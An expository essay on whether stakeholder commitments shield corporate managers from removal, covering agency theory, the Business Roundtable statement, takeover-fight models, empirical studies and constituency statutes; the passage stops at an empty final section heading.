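# Stakeholder commitments as cover for managerial entrenchment, and the 2019 Business Roundtable statement

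## What managerial entrenchment is and how a duty to many groups can serve it

Stakeholder governance is the view that corporate leaders should use their discretion to weigh the interests of a company's stakeholders (employees, customers, suppliers, communities and others it affects) as well as those of its shareholders. The rival view, shareholder primacy, holds that managers should ultimately run the company for its shareholders. Legal scholars have debated the two since the 1930s. The debate returned to the news in August 2019, when the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, issued a statement committing its members to deliver value to all their stakeholders.

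Critics of stakeholder governance argue that a manager who is accountable to every group can't be held to account by any of them. She can defend falling profits by pointing to the jobs she protected, and job cuts by pointing to the shareholders. On this account, the promise to stakeholders mainly benefits the manager who makes it, because it removes the one test she could clearly fail. This objection has little to do with whether workers or towns deserve better treatment.

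### Managers and the people they work for

The charge rests on a standard idea in economics. A principal hires an agent and leaves her some freedom in how to do the work. The agent has her own aims, and the principal cannot always watch her. The resulting loss to the principal is called the agency problem. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) built an account of the company on this idea, with shareholders as principals and managers as agents. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had already raised the worry in 1932, when they documented that thousands of scattered American shareholders owned large companies they did not control.

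Tirole (2005), in *The Theory of Corporate Finance*, sorts managers' misuse of that freedom into four kinds: insufficient effort, extravagant investment, self-dealing and entrenchment. Insufficient effort means avoiding unpleasant tasks, such as dropping a costly supplier or taking a harder line on wages, rather than working short hours, since most top executives work very long ones. Self-dealing increases what economists call private benefits of control, the personal gains from running a company that managers do not share with its owners, such as a jet, a stadium box or a job for a friend. Shareholders seem to read such perks as a bad sign. Tirole reports David Yermack's finding that a company's share price drops by about 2 percent, relative to expectations, when the company first discloses that its chief executive has personal use of its aircraft.

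Managerial entrenchment is anything that makes managers harder to remove or discipline when they perform badly. Some of Tirole's examples look like ordinary business decisions. A manager may keep investing in a declining industry because she is good at running that sort of company and a successor would not be. She may also use creative accounting to hide a bad year, lobby for laws that limit what shareholders can do, or fight off a hostile takeover (an outsider's attempt to buy the company over the managers' objections) even when shareholders would gladly accept the price. Entrenchment deserves separate attention because shareholders can tolerate another failure, such as a wasteful purchase, if they can replace the manager responsible, and entrenchment makes that harder.

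Managerial entrenchment is also hard to prove. Scandals tend to be about self-dealing, which leaves records. But a manager who resists a takeover may be trying to keep her job, or she may honestly believe that the bid is too low.

### Jensen's argument about maximizing several things

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), Michael Jensen argued that nobody can maximize two things at once unless they always rise and fall together. If a company wants both profit and market share and its prices start out very high, a price cut may increase both. Eventually, though, each further cut gains market share but loses profit, and the manager has to decide how much profit to give up for a given gain in market share. Jensen complained that stakeholder theorists decline to provide a rule for making such tradeoffs. Without one, she cannot make a reasoned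 choice, and nobody can show afterwards that she chose badly.

His own rule was to maximize the long-run market value of the whole company, counting its debt as well as its shares. A manager who follows this rule still has to treat workers and customers decently, because a company that cheats them will not be worth much for long. She stops improving their treatment when doing so no longer adds value.

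*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2020), the article that set off much of the recent debate, argues that companies reach that point constantly. Its example is a company that already pays enough to attract and keep good staff, funds all its worthwhile investments and has money left for dividends. Such a company could always pay the staff a little more and the shareholders a little less. Most large profitable companies are in this position every year. Tirole (2001), in *Corporate Governance*, found a related difficulty in organizing a company for its stakeholders. Managers would lack a clear mission, a board of rival representatives would deadlock, and the company could credibly promise less of its income to investors, who would then lend it less.

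Jensen's argument allows a company to have several goals if it fixes the exchange rates between them in advance, for example by setting how many dollars of profit it would give up to avoid one injury. It would then have a single objective again, a weighted sum, and its managers could fail to meet it. Shareholder value is also somewhat less of a single objective than the argument needs. Mayer (2020), in *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism*, a reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita, observes that shareholders differ in their appetite for risk, time horizons and forecasts, so directors who serve only shareholders must still balance their interests. That is right in theory, but in practice shareholders have a share price, a public number that managers do not set themselves, and no such number exists for the combined interests of all stakeholders.

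### Choosing the yardstick afterwards

Suppose a board can judge its chief executive on either profit or employee satisfaction, and she has an even chance of passing each, independently of the other. If the board chooses the measure at the start of the year, she passes half the time. If she can choose it herself after seeing the results, she fails only when both are bad, which happens one time in four. Her chance of passing rises from one half to three quarters without any improvement in her work.

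The problem gets worse as a manager has more measures to choose from. The Business Roundtable's statement lists five groups: customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders. If she has an even chance of passing each of five independent measures, and can choose which one counts after seeing the results, she passes 31 times in 32.

The board also learns less about which managers to keep. Suppose a good manager has a 70 percent chance of passing each of two independent measures, and a bad manager has a 30 percent chance. If the board names one measure in advance, 70 percent of bad managers fail. If managers can choose the measure afterwards, only 49 percent of bad managers fail, because they have to miss both. Failure is then stronger evidence that a manager is bad, since only 9 percent of good managers miss both, but about half of bad managers pass.

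Two measures can make a chief executive's job harder to keep if the board requires her to pass both, since she would then succeed only one time in four. Whether they protect her depends on who chooses between them and when, and on how they move together. If profit and satisfaction always rose and fell together, the choice would be worth nothing to her, but if one rose exactly when the other fell, she could always choose the one that rose and would never fail. The excuse therefore works best where the interests of shareholders and stakeholders conflict, which is where a board most needs to judge her decisions.

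Setting stakeholder targets in advance helps only if someone other than the executives sets them. Bebchuk and Tallarita warn that executives whose pay depends on such targets may choose ones that they expect to reach anyway or that hardly matter.

### Two dangers

Bebchuk and Tallarita say they support stakeholders' interests. They favor labor laws, consumer protection and carbon taxes, but oppose stakeholder governance because they think it would do harm in two ways.

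The first danger is that corporate leaders become less accountable. Stakeholder governance loosens managers' duty to shareholders without creating an enforceable duty to anyone else, since its supporters do not propose to let workers or customers vote directors out or sue them. As a result, large investment funds might defer more to managers and side with them against hedge funds that buy a stake in a company and press for changes at the top. Lawmakers might also pass rules that shield managers, as most American states did in the 1980s and 1990s with constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider stakeholders in their decisions.

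The two authors cite Martin Lipton, a corporate lawyer who has advised managements for decades, as evidence of the pattern. Lipton has invoked the interests of employees and communities to support directors' right to refuse a takeover and five-year terms for directors. He has also argued against making it easier for shareholders to nominate or replace directors, because shareholders are only one group among many. A 2017 bill in the US Senate would have made hedge funds disclose more about their purchases, and its sponsors said that such funds profit "at the expense of workers, taxpayers, and local communities." These examples don't prove that anyone was insincere, but they do show that people invoke stakeholders' interests to defend rules that keep directors in place.

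Managers under less pressure sometimes treat workers better, since they may supervise loosely or put off a painful round of layoffs. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, whose work Tirole cites, found that wages rose by 1 to 2 percent after states passed laws against takeovers. Bebchuk and Tallarita call such benefits coincidental. A chief executive who can sell the company to whichever bidder promises to keep her on may choose one who also keeps the workers, or one who fires them. The wage finding suggests that employees benefit more regularly than Bebchuk and Tallarita allow, but it doesn't show that customers or people who live near a factory benefit too.

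The second danger Bebchuk and Tallarita describe is that pledges weaken the demand for outside regulation. Campaigners who expect companies to reform themselves may put less effort into changing the law, and others may promote stakeholder governance instead. Legislators who share that expectation may leave matters to the companies. This argument assumes that legal reform is possible. Bebchuk and Tallarita acknowledge the assumption, and they expect significant reforms to come eventually, though against heavy resistance.

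This second argument is a forecast about politics, and it is weaker than the first. In *Stark Choices for Corporate Reform* (2023), the law professor Aneil Kovvali disputes the idea that reform inside companies must come at the expense of reform by government. Gatti and Ondersma defend that idea against him in *The Perils of a Stakeholderist Corporate Law Reform* (2023), and add that executives could choose the changes that suited them. Settling the dispute would require evidence that a law failed or was delayed because companies had made promises.

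### Three claims that critics run together

People who call stakeholder governance a cover for managers often have different accusations in mind:

1. Social spending serves managers' private interests.
2. Stakeholder pledges leave companies' conduct unchanged.
3. Stakeholder language, or an alliance with stakeholders, protects managers from removal.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. A chief executive can gain from social spending without making a pledge, for example by giving company money to her old university. A company can also sign a pledge, change nothing, and still fire its chief executive.

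To test whether social spending serves managers, researchers have to look at where the money goes and who decides. It is evidence of self-interest if gifts go to charities with personal ties to the chief executive, or if spending shrinks when she owns more of the company and so pays for more of it herself. A fall in the share price after a donation is weaker evidence, because even a gift that goes entirely to the poor can cost shareholders money.

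Testing the claim that pledges change nothing requires comparing companies that made them with similar companies that did not, before and after the pledges, on things that matter to stakeholders, such as wages, injuries, pollution and broken laws. Finding no difference would support the claim if the measures were good enough to detect one. It would reveal little about motive, since the companies may have signed cynically or because they thought they already behaved well.

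The accusation that managers use stakeholder commitments to protect themselves from removal is the one that properly counts as entrenchment, and it is the hardest to establish. It requires evidence from dismissals, takeovers and lost votes that managers who performed badly and talked about stakeholders kept their jobs longer than managers who performed just as badly and did not. Even that comparison can mislead, because managers who sense trouble have more reason to start talking about stakeholders. They might then lose their jobs more often than their peers even if the talk helped them a little. Bebchuk and Tallarita themselves cite one piece of evidence against the accusation, a 2020 study by Taekjin Shin and Jihae You of chief executives' annual letters and dismissals. They take it to show that executives advance their interests by using the language of shareholders rather than that of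 stakeholders.

Critics commonly complain that stakeholder pledges are empty and that they waste shareholders' money on good causes, but pledges that leave conduct unchanged cannot waste money in that way. Bebchuk and Tallarita wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the Business Roundtable's new definition of corporate purpose was largely for show. Stuttaford (2021), in *'Stakeholder Capitalism' a Sham?*, replied in *National Review* that unfortunately it was not. All three reject stakeholder governance, but for conflicting reasons. A critic can consistently argue that pledges do nothing for stakeholders and still cost shareholders money, because managers who face less pressure let the company drift. This argument depends entirely on the claim that pledges protect managers from removal, so evidence that pledges are empty is not enough to support it.

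### The case for stakeholder governance

Defenders of a duty to many groups begin with harm to people who are not shareholders. *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2015) models a large company whose decisions affect how likely its workers and customers are to be harmed. Shareholders pay to prevent that harm but do not suffer all of it, so a company that serves only them spends too little on prevention. This happens in an ordinary competitive market, without any misconduct.

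Mayer makes the point more bluntly by comparing two policies, one that brings enormous benefits to employees, communities or the environment, and one that does nothing for them or harms them but earns shareholders one dollar more. Strict shareholder value requires directors to choose the second. Mayer sees no reason to accept from a board a choice that few people would accept from a neighbor.

Bebchuk and Tallarita favor the usual answer, which is that governments should tax or forbid the harm. Mayer replies that companies told to maximize profit will lobby against the rules, look for ways around them and, where they can, use them to keep out competitors. Both sides think that profit-seeking companies do serious damage to outsiders, but they disagree about whether boards or legislatures are more likely to prevent it.

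Other defenders argue that stakeholder governance helps companies in the long run. Savitt and Kovvali, in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, say that in their daily work they see business leaders neglect the health of their own companies under pressure over share prices and quarterly earnings. A board with more discretion could accept a poor quarter in order to train staff or keep a reliable supplier, and shareholders might end up richer. William Savitt is a partner at Lipton's law firm, so he draws largely on the experience of managements and their advisers. The argument is also not enough to justify stakeholder governance, because Jensen's rule already requires treating workers well if that is profitable in the long run.

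The defenders argue that managers can still be held accountable. Karpoff, in *On a stakeholder model of corporate governance*, would let companies depart from shareholder value where their effects on outsiders are large, provided managers publish a statement of the social benefits next to the ordinary accounts. Mayer goes further, claiming that a stated purpose makes managers more accountable than shareholder value does. Managers can excuse almost any bad year by appealing to "long-term value", but it is clear whether a company has kept a promise to cut carbon emissions by a particular amount.

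This addresses the two-yardstick problem directly, because a purpose that the company publishes in advance is a yardstick that nobody can swap afterwards. Mayer says that large shareholders should write the purpose where a company has them. But where shares are widely scattered, he leaves it to the board both to set the purpose and to deliver it. Berle and Means described such companies in 1932, and in them the directors would be setting the standard by which they are later judged.

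## Takeover fights in which managers turned to workers, towns and activists

Directors who set the standard for their own performance can still lose their jobs in a takeover. When a company does badly, its share price falls, and a bidder can buy enough shares to take control and replace the directors and senior managers. Managers have formal defenses such as the poison pill, which lets existing shareholders buy extra shares at a discount once a bidder's stake passes a set size. They can also seek allies among workers, town councils and environmental groups. These groups have no vote on a bid unless they own shares, but they can lobby governments, threaten boycotts and criticize the bidder in the press. Takeover fights are therefore a good place to check whether stakeholders protect managers from removal.

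### Pacific Lumber and Thyssen

Cespa and Cestone (2007), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Managerial Entrenchment*, describe two such fights. In 1986 the Sierra Club, Earth First! and other environmental groups began an unsuccessful campaign to stop MAXXAM, a company run by Charles Hurwitz, from acquiring the American timber company Pacific Lumber. The groups argued that Pacific Lumber's existing managers were a more reliable partner for the environment and local communities, and much of the press agreed. The *Washington Post* wrote in 1987 of the company's reputation for "enlightened management of its trees and benevolent paternalism for its people", while Hurwitz became the model of an evil corporate raider. Cespa and Cestone complain that the coverage neglected many financial signs that the old management was highly inefficient.

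The German case ended differently. In 1997 the steelmaker Krupp-Hoesch, with help from Deutsche Bank, launched a hostile bid for its competitor Thyssen. Thyssen's managers urged local communities and politicians to lobby against it. Steel towns had an obvious reason to fear a merger between two rival producers, which would probably close some plants. The German public criticized the bid harshly, the regional government of North Rhine-Westphalia applied pressure, and Krupp withdrew. (The two companies merged by agreement in 1999.)

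Thyssen is the better example of entrenchment because its managers recruited the allies and the hostile bid failed. Cespa and Cestone don't report that Pacific Lumber's managers asked the environmentalists for help or promised them anything in return. It is unclear whether Thyssen's managers deserved to lose their jobs, since a town can reasonably prefer a mediocre steelmaker that keeps the local mill open to an excellent one that closes it.

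### When activists back a weak manager

Workers and environmentalists, like most people, would rather deal with a competent company than an incompetent one. Cespa and Cestone built a model to explain why these groups would still fight to keep a bad manager.

In the model, a company can carry on as it is, which benefits nobody, or it can find a better project. Two projects are worth considering. One is more profitable than the other, and one of the two benefits stakeholders, for example because it pollutes less. Sometimes the profitable project and the clean one are the same. Nobody knows which project is which until a manager investigates, and a more talented manager is more likely to find out. The model uses these quantities:

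- *I* and *R* are the talents of the incumbent and the rival, meaning the chance that each discovers what the projects offer. The rival is always more talented.
- *L* is the overlap, the chance that the most profitable project is also the one stakeholders prefer.
- *P* is formal protection, the chance that an outside rule forces the manager to choose the stakeholders' project, whoever the manager is. The rule could be a law with a regulator behind it, or a company policy that an independent auditor checks.
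- *C* is the incumbent's concessions, the chance that she will choose the stakeholders' project at the expense of profit when no rule makes her.

The chance that a rival appears and the chance that an activist campaign then blocks him also matter.

The incumbent moves first and decides how much to concede. Her promise has to be believable, so in the model she changes her own preferences. She might train in environmental management, spend long hours with local groups, or join a campaigning organization whose members' approval she would hate to lose. Cespa and Cestone mention William Clay Ford Jr., who was an active member of the Sierra Club while he ran Ford. A rival may then appear, and the activists decide whether to campaign against him. Whoever ends up in control looks for a project and chooses one.

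Activists compare what they can expect from each manager. The rival discovers the projects with probability *R*. He then picks the one that stakeholders prefer if it happens to be the most profitable or if a rule forces him to, which gives them a chance of

*R* × [*L* + (1 − *L*)*P*].

The incumbent discovers the projects less often, but when profit and stakeholders conflict and no rule applies, she may side with stakeholders anyway. They get their project from her with probability

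*I* × [*L* + (1 − *L*)*P* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *P*)*C*].

Activists back her if the second expression is at least as large as the first. Rearranging gives the smallest concession that will buy their support:

*C* ≥ (*R* − *I*) × [*L* + (1 − *L*)*P*] / [*I* × (1 − *L*)(1 − *P*)].

Suppose the incumbent's talent is 0.5, the rival's is 0.8, and the overlap is 0.5. Without formal protection, stakeholders get what they want from the rival 40 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.5). They get it from an incumbent who concedes nothing only 25 percent of the time, so they prefer the rival. If the incumbent concedes 0.6, she matches the rival's 40 percent, and if she concedes more, stakeholders do better with her. Given what the activists want, they are then right to campaign for the less competent manager.

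Formal protection changes this, because the rival has to obey the rules too.

| Formal protection | Chance stakeholders get their project from the rival | The most the incumbent can offer | Concession she needs to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 50% | 1.8 (impossible) |

The incumbent can never offer activists more than a 50 percent chance of a project that suits stakeholders, since she discovers the projects only half the time. With protection of 0.5, she would have to make concessions with probability 1.8 to keep the activists, which is impossible. In this example, no alliance is possible once protection rises above 0.25. A larger overlap between profit and stakeholder interests has the same effect. If the profitable project suited stakeholders 70 percent of the time, the rival would deliver a project that suits them 56 percent of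 the time, and the activists would side with him even without protective rules.

The incumbent also has to want the deal. Concessions lower profits, and she owns shares, so they cost her money for as long as she stays. In return, she keeps her private benefits of control if a rival appears and the campaign stops him. Suppose the profitable project always succeeds, the other project succeeds half the time, a campaign works half the time, and control is worth twice as much to her as her share of the profit from a successful project. If there is no formal protection and a rival appears 5 percent of the time, she will concede at most about 0.35, which is too little for the activists. If a rival appears 10 percent of the time, she will concede up to about 0.72, which is enough for them to accept.

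Managers are therefore likely to court activists most when their own jobs are least secure. Cespa and Cestone think this explains why political and media support became more valuable to European managers after reforms made the usual takeover defenses harder to use.

Cespa and Cestone acknowledge that a rival could make promises too, but argue that the incumbent is often better placed to build relationships with stakeholders, especially when the bidder comes from another country or industry. Their example is the 2005 fight over the Italian bank Antonveneta, in which Gianpiero Fiorani, a manager with local roots, bid against the Dutch bank ABN Amro. The Northern League, a party that represented northern Italian communities, worried that a Dutch owner would lend less to small businesses there. ABN Amro's chief executive publicly pledged to keep supporting the local economy, but at first he convinced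 nobody with influence. His bank won control only after Italian judges froze Fiorani's voting rights because he had acquired his initial stake illegally. The case suggests that outsiders' promises are less convincing, but Fiorani was himself a bidder, so it is more about local connections than about incumbents.

### What binding rules do to the alliance

In the model, shareholders can gain from rules that protect stakeholders, because they do better under a good manager bound by such a rule than under a bad one who keeps her job by making concessions to stakeholders. In the example above, a rival bound by protection of slightly more than 0.25 would earn about 6 percent less than a rival free to maximize profit. An incumbent who stayed in power by conceding 0.6 would earn only a little over half as much as the unconstrained rival.

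It matters that the rule binds whoever is in charge. A constituency statute only permits directors to consider stakeholders, so activists could not count on the next manager to do so.

Cespa and Cestone argue that if rivals appear often enough, no protection short of the maximum will break the alliance, so shareholders should accept some shelter for incumbents. Their own model doesn't support this, because their calculation ignores the ceiling on concessions. In one of their examples, with talents of 0.1 and 0.5 and an overlap of 0.1, they put the protection needed at 0.49. At that level the activists would demand concessions of about 4.7 on a scale that stops at 1. With the ceiling applied, protection just above 0.11 would break the alliance, however often rivals appeared. Shareholders would then want as many challenges to the incumbent as possible, so correcting the mistake strengthens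 the case for binding rules.

The model also implies that stakeholders are better off when managers are easier to replace, even if they sometimes help to save one. If no alliance forms, they benefit from a more competent successor. If one does form, a frightened manager concedes more than a comfortable one. A chief executive with a tame board and a poison pill has no need of the Sierra Club. (The result assumes that activists have some bargaining power. If the incumbent could always get away with the smallest acceptable concession, a greater threat would not make her offer more.)

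There is a little evidence that activists see it this way. Cespa and Cestone cite a 2005 report by the Social Investment Forum, an association for socially responsible investors, which found that socially responsible funds were more likely than conventional ones to vote for removing poison pills. But these funds own shares, so they also have an ordinary investor's reason to dislike poison pills.

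Finally, weak managers can be expected to oppose binding rules on how they treat stakeholders. A manager who survives because activists trust her personally loses that advantage if the law requires her successor to treat stakeholders just as well. Cespa and Cestone connect this to the economist Martin Hellwig's observation that managers who profess concern for social responsibility are often reluctant to have stakeholders' interests written into company governance rules. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had made a similar point in 1989. If an agreement rests on the manager's word, the trust behind it leaves with her, while a written contract stays with the company.

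A manager's opposition to regulation is weak evidence of entrenchment, however. In the version of the model without activists, managers also dislike formal protection because it lowers the value of their shares, so a competent executive with nothing to hide would lobby against the same law. Opposition is stronger evidence when the executive says she already does everything the law would require.

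### Managers and workers as natural allies

Pagano and Volpin (2005), in *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about formal protection. They study workers rather than environmentalists. In their model, the manager already prefers to treat workers generously because most of the cost falls on someone else, so she doesn't need to change her preferences to win their support.

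A company can get its employees to work hard by watching them closely or by paying them so well that they don't want to risk losing the job. Suppose that effort costs a worker the equivalent of $2,000 a year. If a worker who slacks off has a one in four chance of getting caught, the job has to pay $8,000 more than he could earn elsewhere. If the chance is one in two, $4,000 is enough. In a company with 1,000 employees, closer supervision would save $4 million a year in wages.

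Whether the person in control cuts wages and supervises workers more closely depends on their share of the savings. A manager with 1 percent of the shares would gain $40,000, but she would have to check up on people and fire some of them. If avoiding that unpleasant work is worth $100,000 to her, she pays the higher wages. An outsider who has bought half the company would gain $2 million, so he cuts wages and increases supervision. The workers therefore prefer the incumbent, and they can trust her to remain generous after the threat has passed because she would still rather pay them more than supervise them closely.

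In Pagano and Volpin's model, a manager can use workers to resist a takeover in two ways. She can give them long-term contracts at high wages, which make the company less attractive because a buyer has less to cut. Pagano and Volpin call workers on such contracts a "shark repellent". Workers whose wages a buyer could still cut can act as "white squires", a term for friendly investors who help to fend off a bid. They lobby and demonstrate against the bid and refuse to sell any shares they own. The model predicts that managers with small stakes and large private benefits of control will set up employee share plans for this purpose. Pagano and Volpin think the argument extends to generous supplier contracts and long-term commitments to environmental or charitable groups.

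Strong employment protection helps incumbent managers, because a high-wage contract deters a buyer only if the law stops the buyer from cancelling it. Hostile takeovers should therefore be rarer in countries with such protection.

The two models differ largely because they make different assumptions about the source of a takeover's profits. Pagano and Volpin assume that the buyer profits by taking money from workers. Cespa and Cestone assume that he finds better projects, some of which also benefit stakeholders, and they acknowledge that their results move toward Pagano and Volpin's as that overlap shrinks to zero. The evidence they cite on whether takeovers reduce wages is mixed. The answer probably depends on the bidder's plans, which might be to close half the steel mills in a region or to run a drug company's laboratories better.

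Another difference favors Pagano and Volpin. Cespa and Cestone treat the chance that a rival appears as fixed, so in their model stronger stakeholder protection can't discourage bids. In reality, a rule that makes a company less profitable for its next owner will put off some bidders. A law that applies equally to every manager may well end the incumbent's alliances with stakeholders and still leave her safer. Which effect is larger probably depends on the rule. A pollution limit that costs little and applies to the whole industry shouldn't deter many buyers, but a ban on layoffs might deter most of them.

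Bertrand and Mullainathan found that wages rose after states passed antitakeover laws. This fits Pagano and Volpin's picture of managers who like a quiet life better than it fits the idea that managers are generous because they need protection from takeovers, since the laws had just given them some protection.

### Tests of the alliance

*Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* is the most direct test of Pagano and Volpin's theory. It examines 3,778 acquisitions by large American companies between 1996 and 2009 to see what happens when employees own at least 5 percent of their company's shares. These employees might restrain managers, because a foolish purchase would hurt the employees' savings. Or they might shield managers from takeovers in return for good treatment, and the managers would then feel free to make foolish purchases.

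The results support the second possibility. Share prices reacted worse to acquisition announcements by companies with large employee shareholdings. Among companies that made empire-building acquisitions, those with large employee shareholdings were also significantly less likely to receive a takeover bid over the next three years. The poor share-price reactions were concentrated in companies that treated workers well, paid unusually high wages or had more union members, where workers had the most to protect. An ordinary takeover defense like a poison pill works no matter how a company treats its staff, so this pattern is hard to explain without something like an exchange between managers and workers.

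The finding isn't proof, because companies with large employee shareholdings may differ from others in ways that make them both worse at acquisitions and less attractive to buyers. But the study looks at whether anyone tried to take control after managers made bad decisions. This is close to what the charge of entrenchment is about, and few other studies examine it.

Research on stakeholders in general has been less direct. *Managerial Entrenchment and Corporate Social Performance* (2008), by Jordi Surroca and Josep Tribó, covers 358 companies in 22 countries from 2002 to 2005. They expected entrenched managers to collude with stakeholders, particularly in companies with efficient internal controls, and report that entrenchment combined with social initiatives is especially bad for financial performance. In an earlier conference version with a larger sample, they measured entrenchment by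 takeover defenses, violations of shareholders' rights and shares with unequal votes. When entrenchment increased, a company's social rating tended to rise the next year. This link appeared only where ownership was dispersed, which they take as evidence that managers, rather than large shareholders, were responsible for it.

The conference version's statistics are a reason for caution. In its year-to-year comparisons, no company adopts a takeover defense, and about six in ten drop the ones they had. That is hard to believe and may reflect a change in how the rating firm collected its data. If the figures are right, the finding is really that companies that dropped their defenses improved their social ratings less than the others did.

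A link between takeover defenses and social spending would also be hard to interpret. According to Cespa and Cestone, managers with good formal defenses need allies less and should spend less on them. If well-defended managers spend more, they may just enjoy being generous with the company's money. This would support the claim that social spending serves managers, but it would not show that it keeps them in their jobs.

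Surroca and Tribó (2009) later found that entrenchment seems to do some good under certain conditions. In *Is Managerial Entrenchment Always Bad?*, a working paper from the Universidad Carlos III in Madrid, they studied 279 companies in 22 countries and separated the English-speaking countries from continental Europe and Japan. In both groups, more entrenched managers went on to raise their companies' social ratings. The combination of entrenchment and social spending went with a higher Tobin's q (roughly, a company's market value divided by the value of its assets) in the English-speaking countries, but a lower one in continental Europe and Japan.

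Their explanation for the English-speaking countries resembles Savitt and Kovvali's case for giving boards more discretion, which is that managers with some protection from impatient investors can invest for the long term. A German or Japanese company is more likely to have a patient major shareholder, such as a bank or family, with inside information. Its managers can't justify protection in the same way, so when they entrench themselves and court stakeholders, they are more likely to be serving their own interests.

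This is plausible, but the paper's measure of entrenchment is crude. It adds up five indicators, one of which is whether the manager has been in the job for more than three years, as many good managers have.

Surroca, Aguilera and colleagues repeated the analysis with better data in *Is managerial entrenchment always bad and corporate social responsibility always good?* (2020). They followed 3,187 companies in 37 countries from 2002 to 2011 and counted five takeover defenses, including poison pills, golden parachutes (large payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover) and staggered boards, whose directors come up for election in different years. They compared each company with itself over time so that permanent differences between companies would not affect the results.

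In market-based economies such as the United States and Britain, takeover defenses on their own were associated with lower market value, but the difference shrank as a company's social rating rose. Defenses were associated with higher market value once the rating was about 0.7 standard deviations above average, or roughly in the top quarter. In economies such as Germany and Japan, defenses and social activity each slightly worsened the other's effect on market value.

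The effects are small, and the paper is inconsistent about them. It reports that in market-based economies, a one-standard-deviation increase in takeover defenses raises value by 0.45 percent at a company with an average social rating, but by the paper's own threshold, such a company should lose value.

The study also separates internal measures, such as policies to reduce emissions, from external ones, such as public claims and reports. The benefit in market-based economies came only from internal measures, and the harm elsewhere came from external ones. A manager who wanted to improve her image would presumably choose visible activities, so this is some evidence that the American and British companies were doing something other than public relations.

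It doesn't rule out entrenchment. Like Cespa and Cestone, Surroca and colleagues argue that managers who already have formal defenses have little reason to share their gains with stakeholders. If so, a sample of well-defended managers is unlikely to show the kind of alliance that formed around Thyssen, because the managers who most need allies are those facing a bid without a poison pill.

*Can CSR and management entrenchment mix?*, from the business school Esade, reports the researchers' advice that companies in market-based economies should not stand in the way of takeover defenses as long as real social programs accompany them, and that executives' pay should reward both shareholder value and social progress. The study gives limited support for this advice, because market value can rise on average even if some very bad managers keep their jobs, and the study did not check which managers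 would have lost their jobs without the defenses.

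## What directors did when the law let them protect stakeholders in a sale

During the wave of hostile takeovers in the 1980s, managers also asked state legislatures for protection. Some of the resulting laws confirmed that companies could use poison pills. Others made a bidder who had bought a large stake wait before completing a merger. More than thirty states also adopted constituency statutes, which let directors weigh a bid's effects on stakeholders as well as shareholders.

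### Who wanted the statutes

Lawmakers said they were protecting jobs. The memorandum accompanying New York's bill cited the disruption takeovers cause to employees and local communities. Supporters in Nevada argued that directors could use the law to block a takeover that would close a local plant.

In 1988, the economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers offered a theory to match. Workers and suppliers often rely on unwritten promises. An employee who trusts her managers to treat her well later may learn skills that are useless anywhere else. A bidder who never made the managers' unwritten promise can break it and keep the savings. Workers at other companies then learn not to rely on such promises.

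Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita report in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021) that business interests usually led the campaign for these laws, and that sometimes the managers of a company facing a takeover led it themselves. In 1983 Scott Paper backed an antitakeover bill in Pennsylvania while a Canadian investment firm was trying to buy it. One state senator called the state's first proposed constituency statute "big business legislation", but argued that it was also progressive because his constituents worked in big businesses' factories. By 1989, when Pennsylvania was considering a tougher law, many of its largest companies had allied with the United Steelworkers and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions. This was the kind of alliance between managers and workers that Pagano and Volpin describe.

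The unions got very little they could enforce. Almost every statute says that directors "may" consider stakeholders. Connecticut's said "shall" until the legislature changed the word in 2010. None of the statutes explains how to weigh one group against another. Iowa's lets directors decide that the interests of other groups outweigh a financial benefit to shareholders. Georgia's adds that no group has a right to be considered.

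Critics saw the statutes as a defense for incumbents because the laws lack the rule for making tradeoffs that Jensen asked for. A director can turn down a generous bid by saying that it would eliminate jobs, but workers can't use the same statute to stop her from selling.

In 1990, a committee of the American Bar Association urged a narrow reading of these laws, under which directors could help stakeholders only if shareholders also benefited. Few scholars accepted this reading, and Bebchuk and colleagues found no court decision that did. They point out that the narrow reading would make the lobbying for the laws hard to explain, since companies and unions would have spent years seeking a power that directors already had.

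### Why a sale is a good test

Supporters of the statutes expected them to help stakeholders even when directors agreed to sell. A board that can refuse an offer has more bargaining power and could use some of that power to ask for job guarantees.

Sales also avoid a problem in most research on stakeholder governance. In a company that carries on as before, treating workers generously may be profitable, so it is hard to tell whether managers care about workers or are following Jensen's rule. But shareholders who sell all their shares for cash have no financial interest in how the next owner treats anyone. If a guarantee for stakeholders costs the buyer money, the buyer will offer a lower price, so directors who obtain one give up some of the shareholders' money for someone else's benefit.

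The evidence is also unusually good. Public companies must file the merger agreement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, together with a document that tells shareholders how the negotiations went and what the executives will receive. And many of the people negotiating will soon leave, so they have little reason to fear the shareholders afterwards. (They also have little reason to care whether the workers still like them.)

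### Two sets of sales

*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* focuses on sales to private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and have strong incentives to cut costs. It cites research by Steven Davis and others showing that employment at public companies falls by 13 percent in the two years after such a purchase, compared with similar companies. Directors who wanted to protect workers therefore had particular reason to do so in these sales.

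Their sample contains 110 sales between 2000 and 2019, each worth at least $50 million, in 17 states with constituency statutes. They left out states that let companies choose whether the statute applied to them, and sales in which the buyer already owned a fifth of the company. They read every merger agreement and the accompanying filings, and recorded what the terms gave to shareholders, executives, outside directors and each stakeholder group the statutes mention.

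Discussants at academic conferences objected that most of the sales took place before chief executives began to embrace stakeholder governance and that more than half were worth less than $500 million. They also pointed out that all the buyers were private equity firms and that none of the companies was incorporated in Delaware, which is the most important state for American corporate law and never adopted a constituency statute.

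The same authors designed *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID* (2023) to meet these objections. It covers 122 sales of American public companies for more than $1 billion each, announced between April 2020 and March 2022. The companies sold employed almost 650,000 people, and 85 percent of the companies were incorporated in Delaware. About three quarters of the buyers were businesses rather than private equity firms. The period began eight months after the Business Roundtable's statement, when executives were talking about stakeholders more than ever.

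### What each group received

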